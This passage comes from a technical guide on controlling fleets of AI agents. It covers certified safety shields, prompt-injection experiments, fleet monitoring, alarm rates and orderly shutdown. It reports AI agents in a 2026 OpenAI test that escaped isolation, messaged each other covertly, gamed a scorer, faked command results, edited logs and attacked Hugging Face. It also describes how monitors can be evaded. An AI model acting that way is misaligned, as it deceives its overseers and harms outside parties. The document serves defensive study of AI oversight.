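where *n* is the number of samples, *k* the number of possible outcomes and *R* the number of rows with more than one outcome. The radius limits the sum of the differences between the estimated and the true probabilities. The chance that it is too small for any row at all is at most δ.

With 2 outcomes, 15 rows, δ = 0.05 and 4,000 samples, the logarithm is ln(2 × 15/0.05) = ln 600, or about 6.40, so the radius β is √(2 × 6.40/4,000), or about 0.057. Because the two outcomes' probabilities sum to 1, their errors are equal in size, so each estimate can be wrong by at most half the radius, or about 2.8 percentage points. Halving this margin requires four times as many samples.

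With these numbers, the shield can sometimes permit the one-step rollout, which the crossing-out procedure always blocked, however rare incidents were. Suppose the company's logs contain 4,000 rollouts, of which 40 went live during a freeze. The estimated risk is 1%, and the highest risk within the margin is 3.8%. If the company accepts a risk of up to 5% per task, the shield can permit the rollout.

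The company cannot permit two rollouts. If the first goes well, the second adds another 3.8%, so the total is 3.8% + 96.2% × 3.8%, or about 7.5%. To prevent a second rollout, the company would have to add a predicate for "has already started a rollout" and forbid *start* whenever it is true. Even if this doubled the number of rows to 30, the limit for a single rollout would rise only to 4.0%, provided the logs still held 4,000 samples for that row.

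### A limit that holds for every model

The general calculation, called worst-case value iteration, repeats this reasoning for every state. Let Vₖ(*s*) be the highest possible probability of harm within *k* more steps from state *s*. With no steps left, it is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. For each further step,

Vₖ(*s*) = max Σ *q*(*s*′) × Vₖ₋₁(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The maximum covers every permitted action and all probabilities *q* within the margin of error for that action. Unsafe states keep the value 1, and the state after HALT keeps the value 0.

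Because the calculation assumes the most harmful permitted action at every step, it covers any model that the shield restricts, including one that an attacker controls. With δ = 0.05, the result is an upper limit with 95% confidence, and the other 5% allows for logs that were unrepresentative by chance. The company can replace the model without repeating the calculation. Shields have this property by construction, so Baheri and Wei do not claim it as new. Their advance is to obtain the certificate from logs that were not collected for that purpose.

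To choose a shield, the algorithm starts by permitting everything, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the certified risk is within the limit. It gives priority to actions that a competent agent would seldom use and whose removal reduces the risk a lot. A shield that meets the limit always exists, because an agent that can only halt does no harm in this model, though it does no work either.

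A limit of 5% per task is high for a fleet. If the 120 agents completed 1,000 tasks a day, that limit would allow an average of up to 50 harmful outcomes a day. Reducing the margin of error in the example from 2.8 percentage points to 0.1 would take about 3.2 million samples per row, which the company could never collect for many actions. If each of the six groups made a certain call once a day, collecting even 4,000 samples would take almost two years, assuming the groups could pool their logs, which Baheri and Wei leave to future work. Where harm would be serious, the company would do better to forbid the action or redesign the service. The two-phase rollout, for example, removes the need to estimate the probability of harm at the preparation step.

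### Checking the certificate on a grid

Baheri and Wei first tested the method in a simulation where they could calculate the true risk. The agent moves across a 7-by-7 grid from one corner to the opposite one. The nine cells in the middle are unsafe, and each move has a 16% chance of slipping. Without a shield, the worst possible controller reaches an unsafe cell within 16 steps almost every time.

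Experiment 1 used a shield built from 12,000 logged runs, with a risk limit of 10%. The shield certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. Three controllers then ran behind it, 40,000 times each. The one that chose the most harmful permitted moves reached an unsafe cell in about 1.0% of its runs. A competent controller and a random one each did so in 0.0%.

The certified limit was eight times higher than the true risk, and this caution made the shield more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the combinations of state and action, but would have forbidden 25.5% if the method could have used the samples it discarded. The certified limit for the same shield also fell with more data, from 18.9% with 3,000 runs to 2.3% with 120,000.

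The logs used to build a single shield might have been favorable by chance, so Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 100 separate sets of 2,500 runs and another 100 sets of 12,000. In all 200 cases, the true risk was below both the certificate and the 10% limit. The average true risk rose from 0.2% to 0.8% with the larger sets, because better estimates allowed the algorithm to forbid fewer actions.

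### A danger that never appeared in the logs

The other test environment is a simulated file system where the agent must make an authorised change to a production file. It first needs confirmation, which each *read* call has a 50% chance of providing. Two sequences of calls cause harm. In one, the agent gives itself access to production before it has confirmation and then writes or deletes something there. In the other, it deletes a file elsewhere and then sends a message. The predicates record whether the agent is in the protected directory, can write, has confirmation, and has already made a destructive call.

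Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never took either harmful route. They built five shields from these logs, and an adversarial controller tried to cause harm through each shield. They repeated the comparison 200 times.

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the estimates from the logs as exact | 0% | Always | 0% |
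| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0% | Always | 0% |
| Forbids any combination seen fewer than 10 times | None given | Never | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | Never | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's method | 0% | Never | 4.2% |

The plug-in shield, which treated the estimates as exact, gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero, so it certified the system as safe and blocked nothing. Baheri and Wei's method assumes that an action without enough samples will lead to its worst listed outcome, so it blocked the harmful routes. The scripted agent completed its task in 99% of runs behind all five shields.

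The method can therefore guard against a danger that has never occurred, but only if someone has thought of it. If the engineer leaves a possible outcome off the list for an action, the certificate is invalid. Like the hazard analysis, the method depends on people knowing what their tools can do.

### Seven controllers behind the same shield

In Experiment 3, Baheri and Wei replaced the scripted agent with language models but kept the shield they had built from the scripted agent's logs. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings, which made seven controllers including the scripted agent. When the shield blocked a call, the harness prompted the model to try again, and after four blocked calls in a row it halted the task. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the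 production logs and mail them out.

None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded runs, although this does not show that the failure rate is zero. The table gives the results for the scripted agent and for the models with randomness turned off.

| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Task completed without shield | Task completed with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
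| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

Without the shield, the hidden instruction succeeded against the largest model in 31 of 39 attempts. With the shield, the harness blocked the *delete* call in all 39, and the model completed as many tasks as before. The 3-billion-parameter model improved. It tended to request access before it had confirmation, and when the harness refused, it went back and got it. This supports letting a refused agent try again. The smallest model began every run with a forbidden call and kept failing, and every run ended in a halt.

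The experiment supports the claim that one shield can serve very different models, but the test was an easy one. The models are small, and Baheri and Wei designed both the file system and the predicates, so they knew which facts mattered. The certificate does not depend on a model's size as long as the assumptions hold, but a more capable model might use a permitted call in a harmful way that the predicates do not record.

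The maintenance fleet poses a further difficulty because its job is to change the environment that the certificate describes. The certificate remains valid for a new model only if the environment, tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm all stay the same. When an agent deploys a new version of the billing system, the same *write* call may have different effects the next day, and the old logs no longer show how often those effects occur. The company could limit the certificate to services that the agents cannot modify, such as the deployment service and the mail server, and collect new logs whenever its own engineers change one of them.

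Marín and Chaudhary propose estimating risk continuously instead. Their system permits an action only when the evidence for it exceeds the estimated hidden risk by a margin. The system only tightens its limits, never loosens them, and it can always stop the agent. It might detect a change in the environment sooner than a fixed certificate would, but they have not yet tested it experimentally.

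## Monitoring the fleet

A shield guards only against dangers that an engineer has listed, and its certificate is no longer valid once the services change. The company depends on someone noticing the problems that a shield doesn't prevent. Monitors cannot stop anything themselves, so their reports help only if they reach someone who can act in time. In the billing rollout, an alarm at 14:02 rather than 14:10 would have given the operator 28 minutes instead of 20 to cancel the second batch.

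### What to record at each level

Some problems appear in one agent's records and others only in the totals, so each level needs its own.

| Level | What to record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Each tool call with its time, details and result, the key it used, the sub-agents it started, the calls left in its budget, and heartbeats | An agent uses a key that belongs to a different job |
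| Group of 20 | Who holds each table and test server, messages between agents, and similar actions by several agents | Ten agents contact the same unfamiliar server within an hour |
| Fleet of 120 | Total calls, refusals, deployments and spending, the number of running agents, and complaints from customers and other companies | Refund requests double after a release, although every agent's records look normal |

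A heartbeat is a short signal that the harness sends at regular intervals to show that the agent's process is still running. If the harness sends one every ten seconds for each of the 120 agents, the monitor should receive 1,036,800 a day. Suppose the network loses 1% of them at random. An alarm for every missing heartbeat would produce over 10,000 false alarms a day. Waiting for two missing in a row would reduce that to about 100, and waiting for three would reduce it to about one. But with three, the company would learn of a dead agent only after about half a minute.

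A heartbeat shows only that the process is running. An agent that has rerun the same failing test all night still sends heartbeats, so the monitor should also compare the number of calls an agent has made with its progress.

The company should also keep two independent records of important actions and compare them. If the deployment service lists 14 deployments today and the harnesses list only 13, one deployment has probably bypassed the supervisors. Comparing the records is a check on complete mediation, which most of the earlier guarantees depend on.

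Totals across the fleet can reveal patterns that no single agent's record shows. Suppose each of 120 agents contacts an unfamiliar server about once a day for some legitimate reason, so the fleet averages five contacts an hour. If the monitor counts 20 in one hour, no single agent has done anything unusual, but the chance of a total that high is less than one in a million if the agents act independently. The contacts very likely have a common cause, and someone should find out what it is. It may be harmless. For example, all 120 agents might have reacted in the same way to a software package that moved to a new address.

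### Rules with three verdicts

Engineers can write an exact rule for some of these records and have a program check it as each event arrives, which is called runtime verification. The program has seen only part of what the agent will do, so it needs three verdicts. It reports "violated" if no continuation of the record could satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet known" otherwise. Since an agent may run indefinitely, engineers usually consider continuations that never end.

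| Rule | Can the verdict become "violated"? | Can it become "satisfied"? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deploys an unapproved version | Yes, at the first such deployment | No, because the agent could still do it later |
| The agent runs the tests at least once | No, because it could still run them later | Yes, at the first test |
| The agent reports its status within an hour of starting | Yes, after an hour without a report | Yes, when it reports |
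| Whenever the agent locks a table, it eventually unlocks it | No, because it could still unlock the table | No, because it could lock the table again and keep it |

A monitor can never determine from a finite record whether the last rule holds, because an agent that has held a lock for three days might still release it tomorrow. The engineer can solve this by adding a deadline, such as "within ten minutes". The monitor can then detect a violation, but it will also raise an alarm when a legitimate migration takes eleven minutes.

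The engineer builds the monitor by turning the rule into a finite automaton and labeling each state with a verdict. For the first rule, each version starts as "unapproved". An approval moves it to "approved", while a deployment from "unapproved" moves it to "violated", which it never leaves. The engineer finds the "violated" states by looking for states with no allowed continuation, much as the crossing-out procedure looked for states with no way to finish. The automaton contains only the rule's states, not the agent's, so the method works just as well when the agent contains a language model.

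The monitor's verdicts are reliable only if the records are complete and accurate. If the record of an approval is lost, the monitor will report a violation that never happened. Clocks cause a similar problem when a rule covers two groups. Suppose group 3's records show that it released the accounts table at 14:00:02, and group 4's show that it took the table at 14:00:01. If the two clocks can differ by two seconds, nobody can tell from these records whether both groups held the table at once. The database's own record of who held the lock is better evidence.

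### How many alarms are real

Many dangerous calls break no written rule, so the company also needs monitors that estimate how suspicious a call is. At 12,000 calls an hour, even a monitor that wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless calls raises 60 false alarms an hour. If each takes two minutes to review, two people would have to read alarms without a break.

Now suppose one call in 10,000 is unsafe and the monitor catches 90% of those. The fleet makes 1.2 unsafe calls an hour, of which the monitor catches 1.08. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

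1.08 / (1.08 + 60) ≈ 1.8%.

A reviewer would see about 56 false alarms for each real one, and might reasonably start to assume that every alarm is false. So few alarms are real because unsafe calls are rare, and catching more of them would hardly raise the share. Even if the monitor caught every unsafe call, only 2% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 11,000.

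The company can reduce the load by grouping alarms with the same apparent cause into one case, raising the threshold for an alarm, or using a second check at group level to filter which alarms go to a person. The table is based on these assumptions: a case combines five false alarms and takes three minutes to review, a higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the catch rate to 70%, and the second check dismisses 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones.

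| Arrangement | False alarms or cases per hour | Share that are real | Review time per hour | Unsafe calls missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm goes to a person | 60 | 1.8% | 122 minutes | 2.9 |
| Grouping | 12 | 8% | 39 minutes | 2.9 |
| Higher threshold | 12 | 7% | 26 minutes | 8.6 |
| Second check at group level | 6 | 15% | 14 minutes | 4.2 |

Grouping related alarms into one case helps most when one fault affects many agents. If a shared test server fails and all 120 agents trigger an alarm, reviewing the alarms separately takes four hours, while reviewing them as a single case takes a few minutes. However, a reviewer may dismiss a whole case after reading one false alarm in it.

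A higher threshold saves the reviewers' time but triples the number of missed calls. The company can avoid many of the extra misses by setting a different threshold for each tool. In the earlier example, about 120 calls an hour went up to the fleet supervisor. Even a 5% false-alarm rate on those calls would add only six alarms an hour, so the company can set a very low threshold for them and a higher one for reads and tests.

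The second check does best in the table because it can use information the first monitor lacks, such as what the other 19 agents are doing. If it uses the same model and information, it will probably repeat many of the first monitor's false alarms and dismiss far fewer than 90%.

These calculations also assume that unsafe calls and false alarms arrive at a steady rate. An attacker who controlled one agent could have it make hundreds of suspicious but harmless calls, then make a harmful one while the reviewers were busy. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. This attack would be harder if each agent had its own alarm limit and a supervisor put any agent that reached it on hold.

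### The message board at OpenAI

Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, several people at OpenAI saw signs that its agents were getting out of control. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages, and some of them reached the internet.

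*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' transcripts and messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

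The following table draws mostly on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What was visible | To whom | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and agents had forbidden internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | The activity continued in June |
| 27 June | Something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | OpenAI's on-call staff | They advised that the test did not have to stop |
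| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI's incident responders | They took the service offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had published its account | OpenAI, as a customer | It asked whether the attack had affected its data |
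| 19 July | Internal accounts were behaving unusually | OpenAI's monitoring tool and responders | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert |
| 20 July | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI's responders | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack nine days after it began and seven days after it ended. It made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), Hugging Face had detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it.

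Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not recognise its significance. The alerts may have been easier to dismiss because the agents were practising break-ins as part of a test, so suspicious activity was to be expected.

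The incident also prompted a dispute about what had failed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published a brief about it in September. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response all failed at once. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel accepts that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices, but considers it more serious that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a failure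 of the model.

The timeline mostly supports the critics on monitoring. Alerts on 27 June and 5 July reached people who could have stopped the tests for longer but decided not to. The panel's concern still matters for future fleets, because agents that conceal their actions better might not trigger those alerts.

### What an operator can learn from it

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity behind such an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

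The maintenance company could not apply this rule to all of its 61 alarms an hour. If reviewers failed to settle even one alarm in 20, the fleet would have to pause about three times an hour. The company should reserve the rule for alarms that are rarely false.

The best events to set alarms for are those that should never happen. If agents are supposed to work separately, they should not message each other at all, so a single message justifies an alarm. The monitor does not need to understand the message, but it does need to recognise it as one, even if the agents change how they send it. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, the agents found a new way to leave notes there. OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception. For example, the maintenance company could leave a fake key among its billing files. No job needs the key, so any attempt to use it deserves immediate attention.

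Jobs that agents cannot finish are another useful signal. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. OpenAI also found that agents joined the board more often when they had more room to reason. A maintenance agent that has used most of its budget on a bug without making progress should therefore be monitored more closely, or a person should take the bug away from it.

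At group level, the monitor can look at which agents assign work to which others. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to it. A simple count of messages by sender would have revealed this, though no single assignment would have.

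The speed of monitoring matters too. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines, so a daily review of the logs might have come too late.

Finally, an operator needs to listen to outsiders. Hugging Face detected the attack first because it could see its own servers and OpenAI could not. The UN panel's summary page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* says that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The maintenance company should at least publish an address where other companies can report its agents, and somebody with the authority to order a hold should read the reports.

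### When the monitor is a language model

A written rule can detect that an agent has sent a message, but not that the message is a plan to trick the company's tests. To catch such a plan, the company could have a language model read the agents' transcripts. There may be too many for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

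OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning and tool calls, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning focused on internal coding work, not research tests. In preliminary experiments, another model that reviews risky tool calls flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. These results are encouraging, but they come from runs OpenAI already knew to be dangerous, and it does not give a false-alarm rate, so a monitor that flagged every call would have scored even higher.

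The biggest weakness of a learned monitor is that it may fail in the same cases as the agent. If a hidden instruction in a bug report misleads the agent, it may also mislead a monitor that reads the same bug report, especially if both use the same model. Adding more monitors of this kind helps less than one might expect. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of unsafe calls. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1%. But suppose that neither can recognise a certain kind of unsafe call, which makes up 5% of the total. Each then misses about 5.3% of the rest, and together they miss

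5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3% ≈ 5.3%.

A third monitor with the same blind spot would reduce this only to 5.0%.

Lu therefore recommends diverse supervisors, which differ in the models they use, the evidence they examine or the questions they ask. If an agent proposes to upload a file to a shared service, one supervisor could check whether the agent has permission while another considers how the upload would affect other agents. They assess the proposal separately before comparing their findings. The same approach works for monitors. Lu warns that agreement between supervisors does not prove an action is safe, because they may all rely on the same false information. The designer must also specify when activity has to stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree.

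Giving a monitor different evidence from what the agent sees probably helps more than running it on a different model. A monitor that sees only network traffic, for example, cannot be misled by an instruction hidden in a bug report, because it never reads the report.

The agents at OpenAI also tampered with the evidence. In a summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that over 7% of the transcripts contained false results, because agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another. All the cases were small, obvious tests. The agents also changed some logs that they could reach, but Greenblatt and his colleagues did not see them alter the source of the transcripts. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its monitors and graders see. The maintenance company can protect itself by taking its records from the services that carry out the calls,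 where the agents cannot edit them.

A model may also refuse to do the job. According to Help Net Security, Hugging Face needed help analysing more than 17,000 log events, but leading closed models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. A company that plans to use a model for this work should first test it on records of a simulated attack.

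The reasoning a model writes before it acts has been an unusually good source of evidence. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in this reasoning about their attempts to deceive the test's scorer. But in September 2026 it reported that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Reid and colleagues had warned in August that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. The company should use the reasoning while it is informative, but should not rely on it for any alarm that it could base on tool calls, service records or totals instead.

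### Monitoring without feedback to the agent

An agent that learns what the monitor has found may change its behaviour just enough to avoid the next alarm. To reduce this risk, Lu proposes silent monitoring, in which records flow only from the agents and services to the monitor. The monitor does not query the agent, change its inputs or rewards, or store findings where the agent can read them. The findings go to people through a separate channel and can still trigger a shutdown.

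Agents in the maintenance fleet can open logs with the *read* tool, so the company would have to keep the monitor's findings out of the ordinary logs. It should also be careful about using those findings to train future models. If training penalises a model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model might learn to behave well, but it might also learn to misbehave without setting off the alarm.

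The drawback of silent monitoring is that an agent that makes an honest mistake never hears about it. Feedback can help such an agent, as the refusals in Baheri and Wei's experiment did. Supervisors can still give feedback by telling the agent which calls they refuse, while monitors report their suspicions only to the people in charge. Monitoring cannot be completely silent even then, because each refusal reveals something about the rules and each halt reveals something about the monitors. Lu also points out that an agent may recognise that someone is monitoring it anyway, and that the other controls must still work if it does.

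Silence from the monitor itself is harder to interpret, since a crashed monitor raises no alarms either. Lu would end a test whenever evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. A company with live customers could start with a milder response. If the monitor receives no records from group 3 for a minute, the group supervisor could stop granting new *deploy*, *write* and *message* calls until the records return.

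## Stopping the fleet and everything it has started

A hold on new calls does not stop existing sub-agents, programs and scheduled jobs. The stop controller has to stop these too, in the right order. Ending a process too early may trigger new work or leave a database half converted. Agents can also start more work during the cleanup if the controller waits too long to block any remaining way to do so.

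### Choosing what to stop

The person who orders the stop first chooses its scope.

| Scope | When it fits | What the company needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One agent and its sub-agents | The agent keeps editing the wrong files | A separate identity and key for each agent |
| One tool | The deployment service has a fault, so any *deploy* call could do damage | A switch at the service that works for all 120 agents |
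| One group | Several agents in group 3 have read the same hidden instruction | A record of the resources the group shares with others |
| The whole fleet | The shared model has a fault, or nobody knows how far a problem has spread | A route to the stop controller that does not pass through the fleet supervisor |

The smaller scopes depend on separate credentials and good records. If the 20 agents in group 3 share one key, the company can't revoke it for one agent without cutting off the other 19. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving each running agent its own identity, not just each type, and advise against shared credentials. Lu warns that gaps in the record of who started what may force an operator to interrupt unrelated work. When the extent of a problem is unclear, the company could put the whole fleet on hold, which is easy to reverse, and end processes only in the group where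 it has found the problem.

An incident is a bad time to decide who may order a shutdown. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to decide this before they deploy an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

### The order of the steps

Suppose the company decides to stop group 3 in the middle of the billing rollout. The stop controller then takes eight steps:

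1. Forbid new sub-agents. Otherwise the list of things to stop can grow while the controller works through it.
2. Refuse new actions. The supervisors refuse every call except the listed finishing steps, so the agents cannot add to the unfinished work.
3. Disable schedules and restart triggers. Otherwise the installation set for 14:30 goes ahead, and some programs respond to the later steps by starting new work.
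4. Revoke the agents' credentials. This blocks calls that bypass the harness and keeps the agents from interfering with the clean-up.
5. Bring unfinished work to its safe state. The controller uses its own keys and leaves the agents' processes in place for now, because they may hold the only record of a half-finished step.
6. End the processes.
7. Cut the link to the model service. A harness that the controller has missed then gets no further output from the model.
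8. Verify that nothing is still running, waiting or able to restart.

If the company still trusts the agents, for instance because it is only stopping them for maintenance, they can carry out the finishing steps themselves. To do so, they need a key that works only for those steps, and the controller revokes it afterwards.

The operator has to disable the triggers before cutting the agents off, because other software may treat a stopped agent as a failed one and restart it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, replaces a deleted copy of a program if its settings specify a fixed number of copies, so the operator has to set that number to zero first. The agent framework in *EffGen* (2026) retries a failed sub-agent up to twice by default. If a framework like this counted a killed sub-agent as a failure, ending one process could lead to two more attempts at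 the same job.

Another kind of trigger is a program that starts a task when an agent's regular signal stops. For example, a standby program might restart the billing system if the agent managing it stops signalling for a minute. If the controller stops that agent without first disabling the standby program, the program may restart the faulty version. Before stopping the agent, Lu would disable the triggered task and, if a service has to continue, have a trusted replacement take over. Saved instructions, shared memory and altered configuration files can also restart work, so the controller has to disable them and look for work that other agents have already begun because of them.

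Revoking a key works only if a service checks it again. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with a spending limit of $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, the company lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Reid and colleagues conclude that changing an agent's permissions mid-task must interrupt the agent. In the maintenance fleet, services should check the key at every call, and again before each batch of a long job.

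Alternatively, the agents might never hold the keys. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC suggests this in interim advice published on 20 August 2026. A proxy, a program between the agent and the service, can add the credentials to each request. The company can then withdraw access at the proxy, and the agent has no key to copy or pass on.

### When to skip the orderly steps

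The NCSC, quoted by Turner, also says that in an emergency an organisation "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" on its agents immediately. It says that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication with the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that organisations should, where possible, run the agents, their supporting systems and the model separately. This makes it easier to cut the links between them. The advice is provisional, and the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace it.

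Cutting off both the model and the network stops more than either does alone. An agent that loses its model produces no new requests, but a program it wrote earlier can continue to send e-mails. Cutting off the network stops that program from reaching anyone, but an agent whose model runs on the same machine can still delete local files. Blocking the address of one model service also achieves little if the agent can reach another, so the NCSC recommends denying all connections by default and permitting only the necessary ones.

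In an emergency, the controller makes both cuts and revokes the keys at once, then ends the processes, and deals with triggers and half-finished work afterwards. This is justified when the orderly steps would allow more harm than an abrupt stop would cause. Suppose one agent needs ten minutes to finish a batch in a database migration while another is sending 1,000 customer records a minute to a stranger. Waiting could expose 10,000 more records, which can't be undone, but the company can restore a half-converted table from a copy. An abrupt stop is also justified if agents are interfering with the shutdown or if nobody knows what they can reach, because the orderly steps then rely on records that may be wrong.

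Often only part of the activity is dangerous. In this example, the company could block outgoing traffic immediately and let the migration finish its batch, as long as the batch needs nothing from outside.

Stopping the fleet abruptly may set off tasks that run when an expected signal doesn't arrive. Blocking the network limits what these tasks can do, but a program on another company's server might still react to the missing signal. The company running the fleet should therefore keep a list of these programs before anything goes wrong.

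### A stop order that misses an agent

Even an orderly stop can miss a sub-agent that starts just after the controller lists the agents to stop. Suppose the controller lists group 3's agents at 14:10:00 and sends each a stop order. One agent has just requested a sub-agent, which starts at 14:10:01. The sub-agent is not on the list, so it receives no order, and it becomes an orphan when its parent ends. A second round of orders might stop it, but by then it may have started a sub-agent of its own.

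The remedy is to let only one program, the launcher, start sub-agents, and to have it record each one before starting it. Once the launcher rejects further requests, its list is complete and the controller can stop each sub-agent on it.

Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it on to its sub-agents. This spreads the signal quickly, but a crashed orchestrator can't pass it on. It would be safer to have the harness, rather than the model, forward the signal, and to have the controller also contact everything on the launcher's list. For orphans that survive, Reid and colleagues also recommend limiting how long each agent may run and how many may run at once.

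After every agent has received the order to stop, the company still has to find out whether the work has ended. Checking that each agent is idle is not enough, because a message may still be on its way to one of them, and the agent will start working again when it arrives.

### Counting unfinished jobs

In 1980, Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a way to detect when work that starts at one process and spreads through messages has ended. Each process counts the jobs it has sent that the recipients have not yet acknowledged. When a job reaches a process that has nothing to do, the sender becomes that process's parent. The process acknowledges this job only once it has finished its own work and its count is zero. It immediately acknowledges any other job that arrives in the meantime. All the work has ended when the first process is idle and its count is zero.

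Suppose agent A divides a task between B and C, and B passes parts of its share to D and E. The table shows how many unacknowledged jobs each agent has sent.

| Event | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sends jobs to B and C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B sends jobs to D and E | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C and E finish and acknowledge their jobs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D sends a new job to C, then A, B and D finish their own work | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
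| The new job reaches C, which finishes it and acknowledges it to D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D acknowledges its job to B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B acknowledges its job to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the fourth event, all five agents are idle, but the new job is still on its way to C. Anyone who checked the agents one by one would wrongly conclude that the work was over. A's count is still 1 because B is waiting for D, and D is waiting for C. Any unfinished job keeps its sender's count above zero, which makes the sender withhold its own acknowledgement, and so on back to A. The method needs exactly one acknowledgement for each job, five in this case.

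### Finding the messages in transit

A's count shows that something is unfinished but not what it is. A method that K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985 can identify it by taking a snapshot, a consistent record of all the processes and the messages between them. One process records its own state and sends a special message called a marker to every process it can contact. When another process receives its first marker, it records its own state and sends out markers too. Each process then lists the messages that reach it from every other process until that process's marker arrives, and these are the messages that were in transit.

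Suppose an operator without this method asks C at 14:10:00 whether it is idle, and C says yes. At 14:10:01, D sends C a job and becomes idle. At 14:10:02, the operator asks D, which also says yes. Both answers were correct when given, but C is about to start work.

In a snapshot, C would record at 14:10:00 that it was idle and send D a marker. When the marker arrived at 14:10:02, D would record that it had sent a job and would send a marker back. The job would reach C before D's marker, so C would list the job as in transit, and the stop controller could cancel it. This works only if the network loses no messages and delivers messages from one process to another in the order they were sent.

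The recorded state may never have existed at any one moment, because the processes record their states at different times. But if the snapshot contains no running work and no messages in transit, the work has ended, assuming idle processes cannot start again without a message. A program scheduled to wake at 14:30 can start without one, so the controller has to disable schedules before relying on either method.

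### What the company has to enforce outside the agents

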